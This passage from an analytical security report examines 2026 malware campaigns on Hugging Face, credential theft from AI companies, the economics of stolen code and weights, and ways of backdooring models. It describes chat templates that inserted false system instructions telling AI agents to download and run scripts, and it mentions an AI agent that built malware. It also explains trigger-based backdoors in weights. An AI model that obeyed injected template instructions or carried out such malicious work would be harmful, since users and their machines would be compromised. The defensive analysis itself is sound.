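The campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in October 2026 was aimed more directly at people who run AI models. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attacker used seven accounts to upload 31 repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, starting in September. The attacker hoped to reach people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on GPU servers.

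The attack worked on users who had switched on "trust_remote_code", which lets a model's own Python files run. The malware started before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and removed other miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. After Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Someone testing a hub's security would not need to collect the money or return after the hub had removed their accounts. Pluto thinks the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, though it has not identified anyone.

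The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The income was about 18 cents per download, which supports the warning because it would be very little if each download had given the attacker a server with graphics processors for even a few days. Some of the miners also stopped quickly. Nine machines, apparently from one cluster, began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

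The miner in Ultralytics made little use of AI developers' graphics processors, but this attacker sought them. That makes this campaign better evidence than the fake Privacy Filter that AI attracted the attacker. However, the attacker wanted computing power rather than anyone's model.

### A trojan inside a GGUF file

GGUF is a file format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file holds the weights and usually a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear on the user's screen, but it normally cannot run other programs on the computer. JFrog lists only one publicly known case in which loading a GGUF file could run malicious code through its template, caused by a flaw in old versions of one library. The attackers of November 2026 therefore had to get a person or an AI agent to run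 a command for them.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two campaigns. In the first, an account called Mir2k added a remote access trojan to the end of two model files, after the weights, in a section that model-loading programs don't read. The files worked normally. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the chat templates in both files so that the model would begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would unpack and start the trojan. Anyone who had downloaded the files earlier had the trojan but not the command to start it.

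The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the attack could succeed only if the model obeyed and the user had allowed the agent to run such commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

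Mir2k's purpose is clearer. The trojan collects saved browser passwords, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines Monero when the computer is idle. The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models that did not yet exist, such as "Qwen4-27B", apparently to prepare for the next rush of downloads. The attackers were again after things any computer user might have, but they followed AI releases closely to find victims.

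ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives 1,488 and 458 downloads for Mir2k's two models and 482 in total for timdedid's three. Düzgün's title describes these 2,428 downloads as "2400+ victims", although the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found a copy of one, with 173 downloads, on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

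### Takeovers, leaked secrets and loading flaws

An attacker may also be able to take over a name that people already trust. Programs usually request a model by its owner's account name and the model's own name. If the owner deletes the account and somebody else can register the name, they can upload a different model at the old address, and programs written years earlier will download it. Hive Security lists this method, "namespace hijacking", as one of five ways to attack model hubs. There is much less evidence that criminals use it than there is for the methods above. The attackers in those cases didn't need it, because new accounts and copied descriptions worked well enough.

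An attacker who steals an access token that allows changes to a model can also replace its real files, without creating a fake account. In May 2024 Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications, and suspected that someone had reached some of the secrets that users stored there. It cancelled some access tokens. Scans for malicious uploads don't count this incident or the breach of July 2026, because both were break-ins at the hub.

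Flaws in the software that loads models could help attackers reach even careful users. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that Pluto disclosed such a flaw in the Transformers library in June. A crafted configuration file could run an attacker's code even if the user had refused to trust code supplied with the model. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). An attacker might have obtained cloud credentials, login keys and API tokens (Underhill, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, 2026).

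Those are possible losses, not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. The miners whom Pluto found a few months later didn't need it, because they relied on users who had switched the protection off. As long as enough people do that, attackers have little reason to spend time on flaws in Transformers.

### Criminals who only need a web host

Many malicious uploads to Hugging Face have nothing to do with AI models. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog found at the end of November 2026. The attackers created at least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories to lead players of the online game Roblox to a credential stealer. Some of the model repositories were empty.

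Others have used the hub in similar ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security firm Aikido found 42 Spaces with fake login or payment pages imitating 28 brands, including Microsoft, PayPal and Netflix. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes criminals who stored a malicious phone app on the hub and sent victims to it from a fake antivirus program.

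These criminals want free storage at a web address that looks respectable. Counting their pages gives thousands of malicious uploads on Hugging Face, but those pages are not evidence of whether attackers are interested in AI developers.

### What the scans count

Protect AI, one of the firms that scan uploads for Hugging Face, has produced the largest figures. It found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models after examining more than four million, according to The Next Web (2026). However, Nguyen and colleagues report that by April 2025 the firm's database held four million scans of 1.4 million repositories. The Next Web's four million models are therefore probably scans, with many repositories scanned more than once.

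On that reading, 3.7% of the repositories had at least one issue. Most of these issues must be something milder than an attack, such as a file that could run code or that contains an unusual instruction. If they were all attacks, about one repository in 27 would be malicious, and users would almost certainly have noticed.

Nguyen and colleagues took the 16,977 flagged models they studied from the same database in January 2026. The three groups are files that run code when opened, models with hidden changes to their structure, and models with unsafe operations that run when the model is used. The total is less than a third of the earlier 51,700. The newer list may leave out results that were merely suspicious, or Hugging Face and the uploaders may have removed some of the models. The list includes the popular text classifier that turned up in hundreds of code repositories. That classifier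 is more likely to be a useful model in a risky format than an attack that so many developers missed.

Because attacks are so rare, most of the models that even a good scanner flags will be harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 of three million models are attacks, and that a scanner catches all 500 but also flags one in every thousand harmless models. It would raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only about one in seven flagged models would be an attack. Estimating the number of attacks from the number of flags therefore requires knowing the scanner's false-positive rate.

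People make the same mistake as scanners. In *Illegal or restricted content* (Lionhearrtt), a user reported a 44-byte file on Hugging Face as illegal content. The reply explained that the file demonstrated a bug in a program that reads GGUF files, and that its uploader had labelled it as a security test. The user withdrew the complaint.

Some academic studies look more closely at what the code does. MalHug, a detection tool that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, follows how data moves through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous function. This method can separate harmful code from harmless code better than a list of forbidden functions, but it finds only the patterns its designers described in advance. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined models, on Hugging Face and other hubs, that run their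 own code when a user loads them. Many models do this for good reasons, so the study indicates how many opportunities attackers have, not how many they have used.

### Five in three million

Düzgün's scan has the opposite weakness to Protect AI's. The five results are convincing, because Düzgün took the files apart and explained how each attack was meant to work. But all five are GGUF files, and the tool Düzgün published with the results looks for suspicious chat templates and hidden data in such files. Finding malicious pickle files, or fake repositories with malicious scripts, such as the false Privacy Filter, would require a different search. The figure of 1.5 per million is the number of attacks found from one family divided by the number of all models on the hub, the great majority of which aren't in GGUF format.

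*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. Using that number as the denominator is better, and gives a rate of 22 malicious repositories per million.

Another scan of GGUF files, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, or 130 per million, and claims no false positives. It appears undated on a personal website, so it deserves less weight. The two scans could both be right, because *Canary* defines "malicious" broadly. It counts templates that suppress content or change the answer depending on what the user typed, which somebody might write to advertise a product or play a joke.

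| Scan | What it examined | What it found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, in The Next Web | About 1.4 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | About 37,000 |
| JFrog's annual report | About 3 million models | 495 malicious models | 167 |
| Canary | 185,000 GGUF models | 24 malicious templates | 130 |
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | 226,310 repositories | 5 malicious repositories | 22 |
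| Düzgün, whole hub | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious repositories | 1.5 |

A scan on a single day also misses everything the hub has already removed. The false Privacy Filter had been gone for months by 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that, only two days before the scan, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from a campaign run by an AI agent. The scan also missed most of the Roblox repositories, which appeared a few days later.

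The number of malicious files on the hub on a given day is roughly the number uploaded per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. The five GGUF repositories lasted about a week. If that is typical, finding five on one day means attackers upload about 260 a year. But these five disappeared soon after Düzgün published, and files that nobody reports may last much longer. If files typically lasted eight months, as the nullifAI models did, the same five would mean only seven or eight uploads a year. Even this wide range is uncertain, because two accounts uploaded all five.

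### Has the attack rate risen?

The number of Hugging Face models that JFrog flagged as malicious rose from around 100 in 2024 to 495 in its recent annual report, but this is no evidence that a randomly chosen model has become more dangerous. Hugging Face was also growing quickly. The share of flagged models would be unchanged if the hub had held about 600,000 models at the time of the first count, which is believable given that it had at least 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. JFrog may also have improved its scanner between the two counts.

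The individual cases suggest the opposite. The best-known malicious models found in 2024 and early 2025 look like experiments. Between April and November 2026, attackers uploaded the fake Privacy Filter and its six relatives, the 31 repositories with miners, and the five GGUF files. That makes at least 43 repositories, or about 13 for every million on the hub in November, counting only a few well-documented campaigns. The uploaders were plainly after money, except perhaps in the case of timdedid's three files.

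The hub roughly doubled in size between April 2025 and November 2026. That growth might explain an increase from two criminal campaigns to four, but it wouldn't explain the shift from experiments to thefts.

Closer scrutiny may explain part of the increase. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed Pluto's miners, and antivirus programs missed Düzgün's GGUF files, so similar attacks in earlier years could have escaped notice. But the fake Privacy Filter was at the top of a public list, and if a credential stealer had got there in 2024 or 2025, somebody would probably have reported it.

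Published research also seems to have helped criminals. The security firm Pillar Security described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and other researchers tested them on 18 models in early 2026. Düzgün found the method in real attacks that November and knew of no earlier report of a template combined with a program at the end of the file. Experiments on the hub may also have helped criminals by showing what its scanners would let through.

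Real attacks on Hugging Face users have therefore probably become more frequent, though from a very low base, and malicious models remain extremely rare. AI's popularity contributed to the increase because thieves could use the names of models people were eager to download, such as OpenAI's new filter or the next Qwen. In the payoff condition, this raises the chance of success and the number of victims, but not the value of each victim. Only the miners clearly targeted something that AI developers own more of than other people.

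## What attackers gain from a compromised AI developer

Cryptocurrency miners hidden in fake Qwen2 models earned the attacker about $5,000. This is one of the few sums taken from AI developers that outsiders can estimate, because investigators could trace the attacker's wallet. Most other figures are asking prices, or estimates by police and people who track the thieves.

### Computing power and access to AI services

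The income from mining cryptocurrency on a hijacked machine depends on the coin's price, the machine's speed and how long the owner takes to notice. If AI companies will pay more for an hour on a graphics processor than mining brings in, a thief makes more money by selling AI services.

A thief with a stolen key can send questions to a paid model or resell the access at a discount, perhaps to people the provider doesn't serve. The provider bills the key's owner for either use. The attacker who hijacked LiteLLM in October may have had this in mind when testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could reach.

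The more unauthorized use a key's owner overlooks, the more a thief can earn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief resells access at a quarter of the official price. A company that normally spends $2,000 a month on AI might cancel its key once the thief has added $2,000 to the bill, so the thief earns $500. A company that spends $200,000 a month might overlook an extra $20,000, which earns the thief $5,000. As companies spend more on AI, their keys become more valuable to thieves, unless the companies also set tighter spending limits.

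### Half a million credentials, little money

TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, stole credentials on a much larger scale. Australian police estimated in August that the group had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, stolen over half a million credentials and copied at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The police put the victims' clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

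TeamPCP seems to have earned very little. Austin Larsen, a threat analyst at Google, puts its income at a few tens of thousands of dollars, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). If the group earned $50,000, it would have made about $50 per organisation and 10 cents per credential. Clean-up costs of $200 million would come to $200,000 per organisation.

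Larsen was unusually well informed because a Google analyst had joined the group's private chat in March, but members could have made deals outside it. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that police charged one of the two arrested men with dealing in proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more. That threshold is presumably in Australian dollars, and therefore well under US$100,000, so the charge doesn't clearly contradict Larsen. Information Age adds that the men allegedly received an undetermined amount of cryptocurrency.

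Thieves can collect credentials automatically, but to make money from them, someone has to test each one, find out what it opens, and then steal or lock up something the victim will pay for. TeamPCP tried to pass this work to partners. In March the ransomware group Vect, which locks victims' files and demands payment, announced a partnership with TeamPCP. Akamai (2026) took this as a hint that the campaign might soon turn to large-scale extortion. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, also expected extortion attempts within weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Larsen's estimate makes large payments from Vect to TeamPCP unlikely.

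In a second partnership, TeamPCP gave the extortion group ShinyHunters access to its stolen data in return for a percentage of the ransoms. ShinyHunters extorted companies, kept all the money and then publicly broke with TeamPCP. ShinyHunters also gave Larsen the complete log of TeamPCP's chats, according to Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran banda de hackers* (2026). A criminal group can't sue a partner who refuses to pay, so selling stolen credentials through others is risky for the seller too.

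Google also limited TeamPCP's earnings. Its analyst in the group's chat found the server where the stolen credentials were kept, and Google warned AWS and Microsoft in time for them to cancel some before the thieves used them. The low earnings are therefore partly the result of one successful infiltration, and the next group may not be infiltrated. Larsen's estimate also leaves out whatever ShinyHunters and others made from the same data, which may be far more.

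Some of the attackers had goals other than money, such as erasing victims' files, which earns nothing. Xakep, citing Microsoft's analysis, reports that if the malware in Mistral's Python package found links to Israel or Iran, it had a one in six chance of trying to erase the machine.

In May, TeamPCP also ran a contest that offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest supply chain attack with its worm (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). The group promised to pay more for any useful access that entrants obtained. Entrants scored points for the weekly and monthly downloads of the packages they hijacked, so an AI library earned no more points than an equally popular library for building websites.

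### Mercor and its clients' secrets

One victim of the LiteLLM attack, Mercor, held data that was valuable specifically because of AI. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It was valued at $10 billion when it confirmed the breach, according to Nolan (2026). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls it the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

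The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of files, including video interviews and passports. Lapsus$ reportedly auctioned the data, but TechNadu does not report a ransom demand, price or buyer. Mercor confirmed that the attack reached it through LiteLLM but did not confirm how much data the thieves took.

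Mercor's clients reacted quickly. Meta suspended work with the company indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Anthropic also investigated. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed leading companies' methods for training their models. The breach also led to a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

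Passports and interviews, which thieves could have found at any large recruitment firm, made up about three-quarters of the claimed stolen data by size. That share is large partly because video takes up a lot of space. A short document on how a laboratory trains its models might matter more to Meta than all of the interviews.

Attackers can use such a document for extortion even if nobody would buy it. Mercor could lose some of its largest customers if their secrets came out, so it might pay a great deal to prevent that. The amount it could lose depends on how much AI companies spend on training data and how badly they want to keep their methods secret, and both should increase as AI becomes more valuable. But the potential payoff isn't evidence that anyone set out to extort Mercor. The LiteLLM malware collected credentials from roughly 2,500 organisations, and Mercor may have just been one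 of the most profitable to extort.

### The price of Mistral's code

In May, TeamPCP claimed to have about 450 internal repositories from Mistral AI, five gigabytes in total, and publicly offered them for $25,000. By those figures, the average repository would be about 11 megabytes and sell for about $56.

The seller promised to deal with only one buyer, called the price negotiable, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought it within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that TeamPCP would delete the data if Mistral paid the $25,000 itself. The sale was therefore also an extortion attempt, for a remarkably small sum.

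Mistral AI's advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), attributes the attack to an affected developer device, reports no impact on the company's infrastructure and doesn't mention stolen repositories. But Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that a Mistral spokesperson admitted to journalists that attackers had temporarily compromised a code management system on 12 May. The spokesperson said the attackers reached only non-critical repositories and no customer data, hosted services or research environments.

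The low price might mean that TeamPCP was lying, but the group probably did steal some code. Mistral's admission makes a complete invention unlikely, and the spokesperson said the attackers had sent an extract with code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. Nobody has confirmed that they had 450 repositories. Apostol (2026), in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, called the claims unverified, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no samples in the listing.

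The code may have been worth little. Hackread lists the names of 24 repositories, including ones for a website, a finance assistant, customer-service software and something related to a Pfizer tender. Another shares its name with xformers, a freely available library. Mistral publishes some of its software for running and adapting models, so the internal versions may overlap with the public ones. Five gigabytes is also far too little space for the weights of a large language model.

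A rival might still have learned something from the archive. Some names refer to internal software for running and fine-tuning models, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral as saying that it keeps its training logic and datasets secret. If the archive contained that logic, it was worth much more than its $25,000 price. Mistral said the repositories were non-critical, which suggests that the archive didn't contain it, but Mistral has an interest in playing down the loss.

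The low opening price suggests that TeamPCP didn't expect several rivals to bid millions. A need to sell quickly could also explain the price, because passwords in stolen code become useless once the company changes them. But even a thief in a hurry could have held a short auction if those rivals had been willing to pay that much.

TeamPCP's offer to sell GitHub's code supports this explanation. The group stole about 3,800 internal repositories, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub had no evidence that customer information stored outside them was affected. Hackread gives the asking price as $95,000, while a Forbes headline in PulseAugur's *TeamPCP hackers breach GitHub internal repos via malicious VS Code extension* gives $50,000.

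| Code offered | Asking price | Repositories | Price per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | $25,000 | About 450 | $56 |
| GitHub, according to Hackread | $95,000 | About 3,800 | $25 |
| GitHub, according to Forbes | $50,000 | About 3,800 | $13 |

Mistral's code cost two to four times as much per repository, which might reflect interest in AI. The difference might also mean nothing, since repositories range from a few lines to an entire product, and sellers often ask less per item for a large lot. Either way, the sums are tiny for companies of this size. Stolen source code seems to be cheap whoever wrote it, because a legitimate company that used it would risk lawsuits and prosecution, and its engineers would have to hide where their ideas came from. The best explanation for the price is a shortage of buyers combined with fairly ordinary contents.

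It is unclear whether anyone bought the data. On 17 September, a new seller, "mrwho", advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum again. Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May, with at least four matching repository names. The seller was therefore probably offering old data, as Mistral's denial implies. Mrwho could have been the original buyer, a former partner of TeamPCP or someone who had found a free copy.

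The second listing shows another reason to pay little for stolen code. TeamPCP had promised to sell to only one buyer, but a buyer could not check that TeamPCP had deleted its own copy or that nobody else had one.

### Could a thief sell stolen weights?

Mistral's code is a poor guide to the price of a frontier model, because anyone with suitable computers can use stolen weights straight away. A well-funded gang could afford those computers. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly its number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes. That requires at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, or in practice two servers with eight processors each. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor, the two servers would cost about $1,150 a day. Serving thousands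 of paying customers would take many more processors.

But selling the model's services to the public would be hard to hide. The developer could compare the answers with those of its own model, and the thief would leave payment records with whoever rented out the processors. Selling the weights privately would avoid some of these risks, and the buyer could test them by asking the stolen model and the official one the same questions. As with Mistral's code, though, the buyer couldn't stop the thief from selling another copy.

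The price also depends on how soon a free model will catch up, and open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. The most that a buyer should pay is roughly:

b × (L − t)

A stolen model is worth at most b × (L − t) to its buyer, where b is what it earns the buyer each month beyond what the best free model would earn, L is the number of months until a free model catches up, and t is the number of months before the buyer can use the stolen one. If b is $500,000, L is six months and t is two, the model is worth up to $2 million. If AI becomes more valuable and b doubles, the limit rises to $4 million. But if free models also catch up within three months, the limit falls to $1 million, half of what it was originally.

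A criminal who sells weights could make far more than TeamPCP did, but would have to find a rich buyer willing to accept the legal risk and sell within a few months.

### States don't need a buyer

A government can avoid most of these problems. It can run a stolen model secretly in its own data centres, use it for hacking or military research, and study how it works. Free models may not be good enough if it wants to match a rival's best system. Stolen weights should therefore become more valuable to governments as AI becomes more capable, even if no criminal could find a buyer.

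North Korea, the state best known for attacks on open-source software, has been after money. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported Amazon's attribution on 3 August under a headline that linked North Korean hackers to major software attacks. The article's web address tied one group to the whole surge in open-source attacks, but Amazon's claim covered only four compromises. The police case against two Australians also shows that North Korea isn't behind the whole surge.

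North Korean hackers have good financial reasons to target something other than AI. One cryptocurrency theft from a single organisation brought in about $1.4 billion, 56,000 times what TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code. A group skilled enough to rob an AI developer could probably rob a cryptocurrency company too, and it wouldn't need to find a specialist buyer for stolen coins. While cryptocurrency theft remains so much more lucrative, theft for money is weak evidence of interest in AI, even if a state is behind it.

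There is better evidence that Chinese companies want AI secrets. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of its Claude models. If the accusation is true, some organisations want frontier capabilities enough to run a large, covert operation to get them. But the accusation is against companies, not the Chinese government, and the alleged extraction did not require a malicious package.

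Such networks could still increase the demand for credential stealers. Their operators need a steady supply of accounts, and stolen API keys would be one source, though the OECD summary doesn't report that the accused firms used any. A thief with no interest in AI could make money by selling stolen keys to people who want to copy a model.

### Which rewards grow with AI's value

| Reward | Known earnings or asking price | Does it grow as AI becomes more valuable? |
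|---|---|---|
| Mining on stolen computers | About $5,000 from the fake Qwen2 models | Somewhat, as companies buy more graphics processors |
| Access to paid AI services | — | Yes, as victims' AI bills rise |
| Cloud credentials and extortion in general | A few tens of thousands of dollars for TeamPCP | Only as far as AI companies become richer victims |
| Extortion over AI secrets | — | Yes, as AI companies have more to lose |
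| Source code | $25,000 asked for Mistral's | Apparently little |
| Weights sold to a company or gang | — | Only while the model stays well ahead of free ones |
| Weights used by a state | — | Yes, with the model's capabilities |

A dash marks a reward without a reliable public figure.

Criminals can get two of the growing rewards, AI access and extortion over AI secrets, with the credential stealers they already use. They don't need to reach a frontier model or find a buyer for one. V in the payoff condition can therefore rise for attacks on any library that companies use to build AI products. The increase may be small compared with what thieves can earn from cryptocurrency.

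The size of this effect is uncertain because the rewards that should grow most are the ones marked with dashes. The known sums are small enough that other motives, such as the boasting and destruction in TeamPCP's campaign, may explain the attacks as much as money does. If AI's value is starting to attract thieves, the first signs should be higher prices for stolen AI keys and larger ransoms from companies like Mercor, well before anyone openly offers a frontier model for sale.

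## Whether attackers can reach or alter frontier models

Malware from hijacked npm packages ran inside OpenAI twice within about six weeks in 2026. OpenAI holds some of the world's most valuable model weights, so the two cases suggest how far an attack on public packages can get.

### Two infections at OpenAI

On 31 March, a build pipeline that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of the axios library. The pipeline had access to the certificate for ChatGPT's Mac application, the coding tool Codex and the browser Atlas, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). Macs use this certificate to check that an application comes from OpenAI, so a thief could have signed malware with it and passed it off as ChatGPT.

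OpenAI thinks the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, because of the order in which the pipeline ran the malware and loaded the certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed its own settings, which followed a movable version label and accepted new packages no matter how new they were. Waiting one day before accepting a new package would have kept the malicious version out, because npm removed it within hours.

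OpenAI didn't name an attacker, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the hijacking to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069. North Korean hackers therefore had code running in the release pipeline of a frontier developer, though there is no sign that they were targeting OpenAI.

In May, the TanStack attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and this time the malware stole credentials. OpenAI found that it had copied a limited number of them from some of the internal code repositories the two employees could access. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications, and OpenAI had to replace its Mac certificate for the second time in two months.

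OpenAI says that neither attack compromised customer data, its intellectual property or its published software, and that nobody misused the credentials stolen in May. Neither of its statements mentions model weights, but "intellectual property" should include them.

OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm each time, but the public conclusions are OpenAI's own. Its finding of no evidence of further damage is reassuring only if its records were detailed enough to reveal any. Still, OpenAI admitted that it had badly configured a pipeline and kept certificates where an infected laptop could reach them, so it did disclose some embarrassing facts.

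The May case is weaker evidence about OpenAI's defences than it seems, because the malware was an automated credential stealer and may have left the source code alone because its makers hadn't programmed it to take any. A person with the same access could have read the code, as attackers seem to have done at Mistral AI after the same attack. Neither case shows whether an intruder could have reached the model weights.

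Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced that any of these packages infected its own machines. That could reflect better protection, luck or silence.

### From a laptop to the weights

If a credential stealer infects an engineer's laptop at a frontier developer, the attacker gets the engineer's passwords and tokens, but can use them to reach only what the company lets that engineer access. Someone who works on the Mac application has no reason to read the model weights, and a careful company may require a second person's approval even for engineers who do.

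The next barrier is the network. The company can keep the weights on servers that accept connections only from approved machines, so a stolen password doesn't work from the attacker's own computer. The attacker would have to work through an approved machine, where security staff are more likely to notice the intrusion.

Model weights are also hard to copy out of a company's network because they are so large. If the company limited outbound data to one gigabyte an hour, a 1,000-gigabyte model would take about six weeks to copy, while a 100-kilobyte file of passwords would take less than a second. Such a limit is therefore much less effective against theft of credentials than against theft of weights.

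These barriers work best if they fail independently. In that case, an attacker with a 10% chance of getting past each of the three would have a 0.1% chance of getting past all of them. But one account with too many permissions could get an attacker past the first two, as when a single GitHub token gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories in October 2026.

An attacker can also bypass the laptop by compromising the software used for training. Training a model requires frameworks such as PyTorch and many smaller libraries, and that code has to run where the weights are. A malicious version of any of them would already be behind the access controls and the network barrier, and could alter the training run without sending anything out. To prevent this, the company has to review its dependencies before they reach the training machines, and keep its own approved copies instead of downloading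 new versions from a public registry. RAND's two highest security levels require even stricter control of outside software.

Companies disclose little about how they arrange these barriers, but some have said which attackers they expect to stop. In 2025, for example, the security standard that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set for the company's most capable models covered criminal gangs, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically with new methods of attack or a recruited insider. The standard would therefore have covered the axios hijacking, which hit anyone who installed the library, but not a state team that used axios as the first step in a planned attack on Anthropic's weights.

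### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

The closest known link between a supply chain attack and a frontier model involves Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks and offered it only to selected companies. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private chat group had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they used it for harmless tasks.

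To get in, the group needed valid credentials and the model's location. One member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, had the credentials. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group guessed the location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, the supplier of training data. Mercor had been breached through LiteLLM, which had been compromised through Trivy, a free security scanner. The March attack on Trivy therefore helped the group use one of the world's most restricted models in April.

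SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this account comes from a source who gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to support it. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. It had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed several of Anthropic's other models.

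The supply chain attack was probably less important than the contractor's credentials. Without the credentials, the group would have known where the model was but couldn't have used it. Someone who had them might have found the location another way. The group only sent the model questions. There is no report that anyone copied or changed its weights, which would have required getting past barriers like those described above.

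David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get access to the model, then "it's already been breached by China". He is right that thousands of people at about 40 companies may have had access, and any of them could have shared it. But he was guessing about China, and he was talking about use of the model, which is far easier to get than the weights.

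### How to alter a model without leaving malware

An attacker who can't steal a model might still change a model's behaviour. The easiest target is a copy of an open model, which anyone can download, train further on examples that pair a secret trigger with the behaviour they want, and upload to a hub. The other training examples are normal, so the model answers normally unless the trigger appears.

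Malware scanners can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because they search for instructions that a computer would carry out, such as a command to download a program, and the weights file contains only numbers. The Safetensors format doesn't help either, since it only keeps code out of the weights file. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the original's would expose a tampered file that claims to be an exact copy, but most uploads are adapted models, whose numbers are supposed to be different.

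In 2023, the French company Mithril Security showed that an attacker can alter a model without much retraining. The company edited the weights of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions much as before. It then uploaded the edited model, which it called "PoisonGPT", to Hugging Face under a publisher name one letter different from that of the real publisher, EleutherAI.

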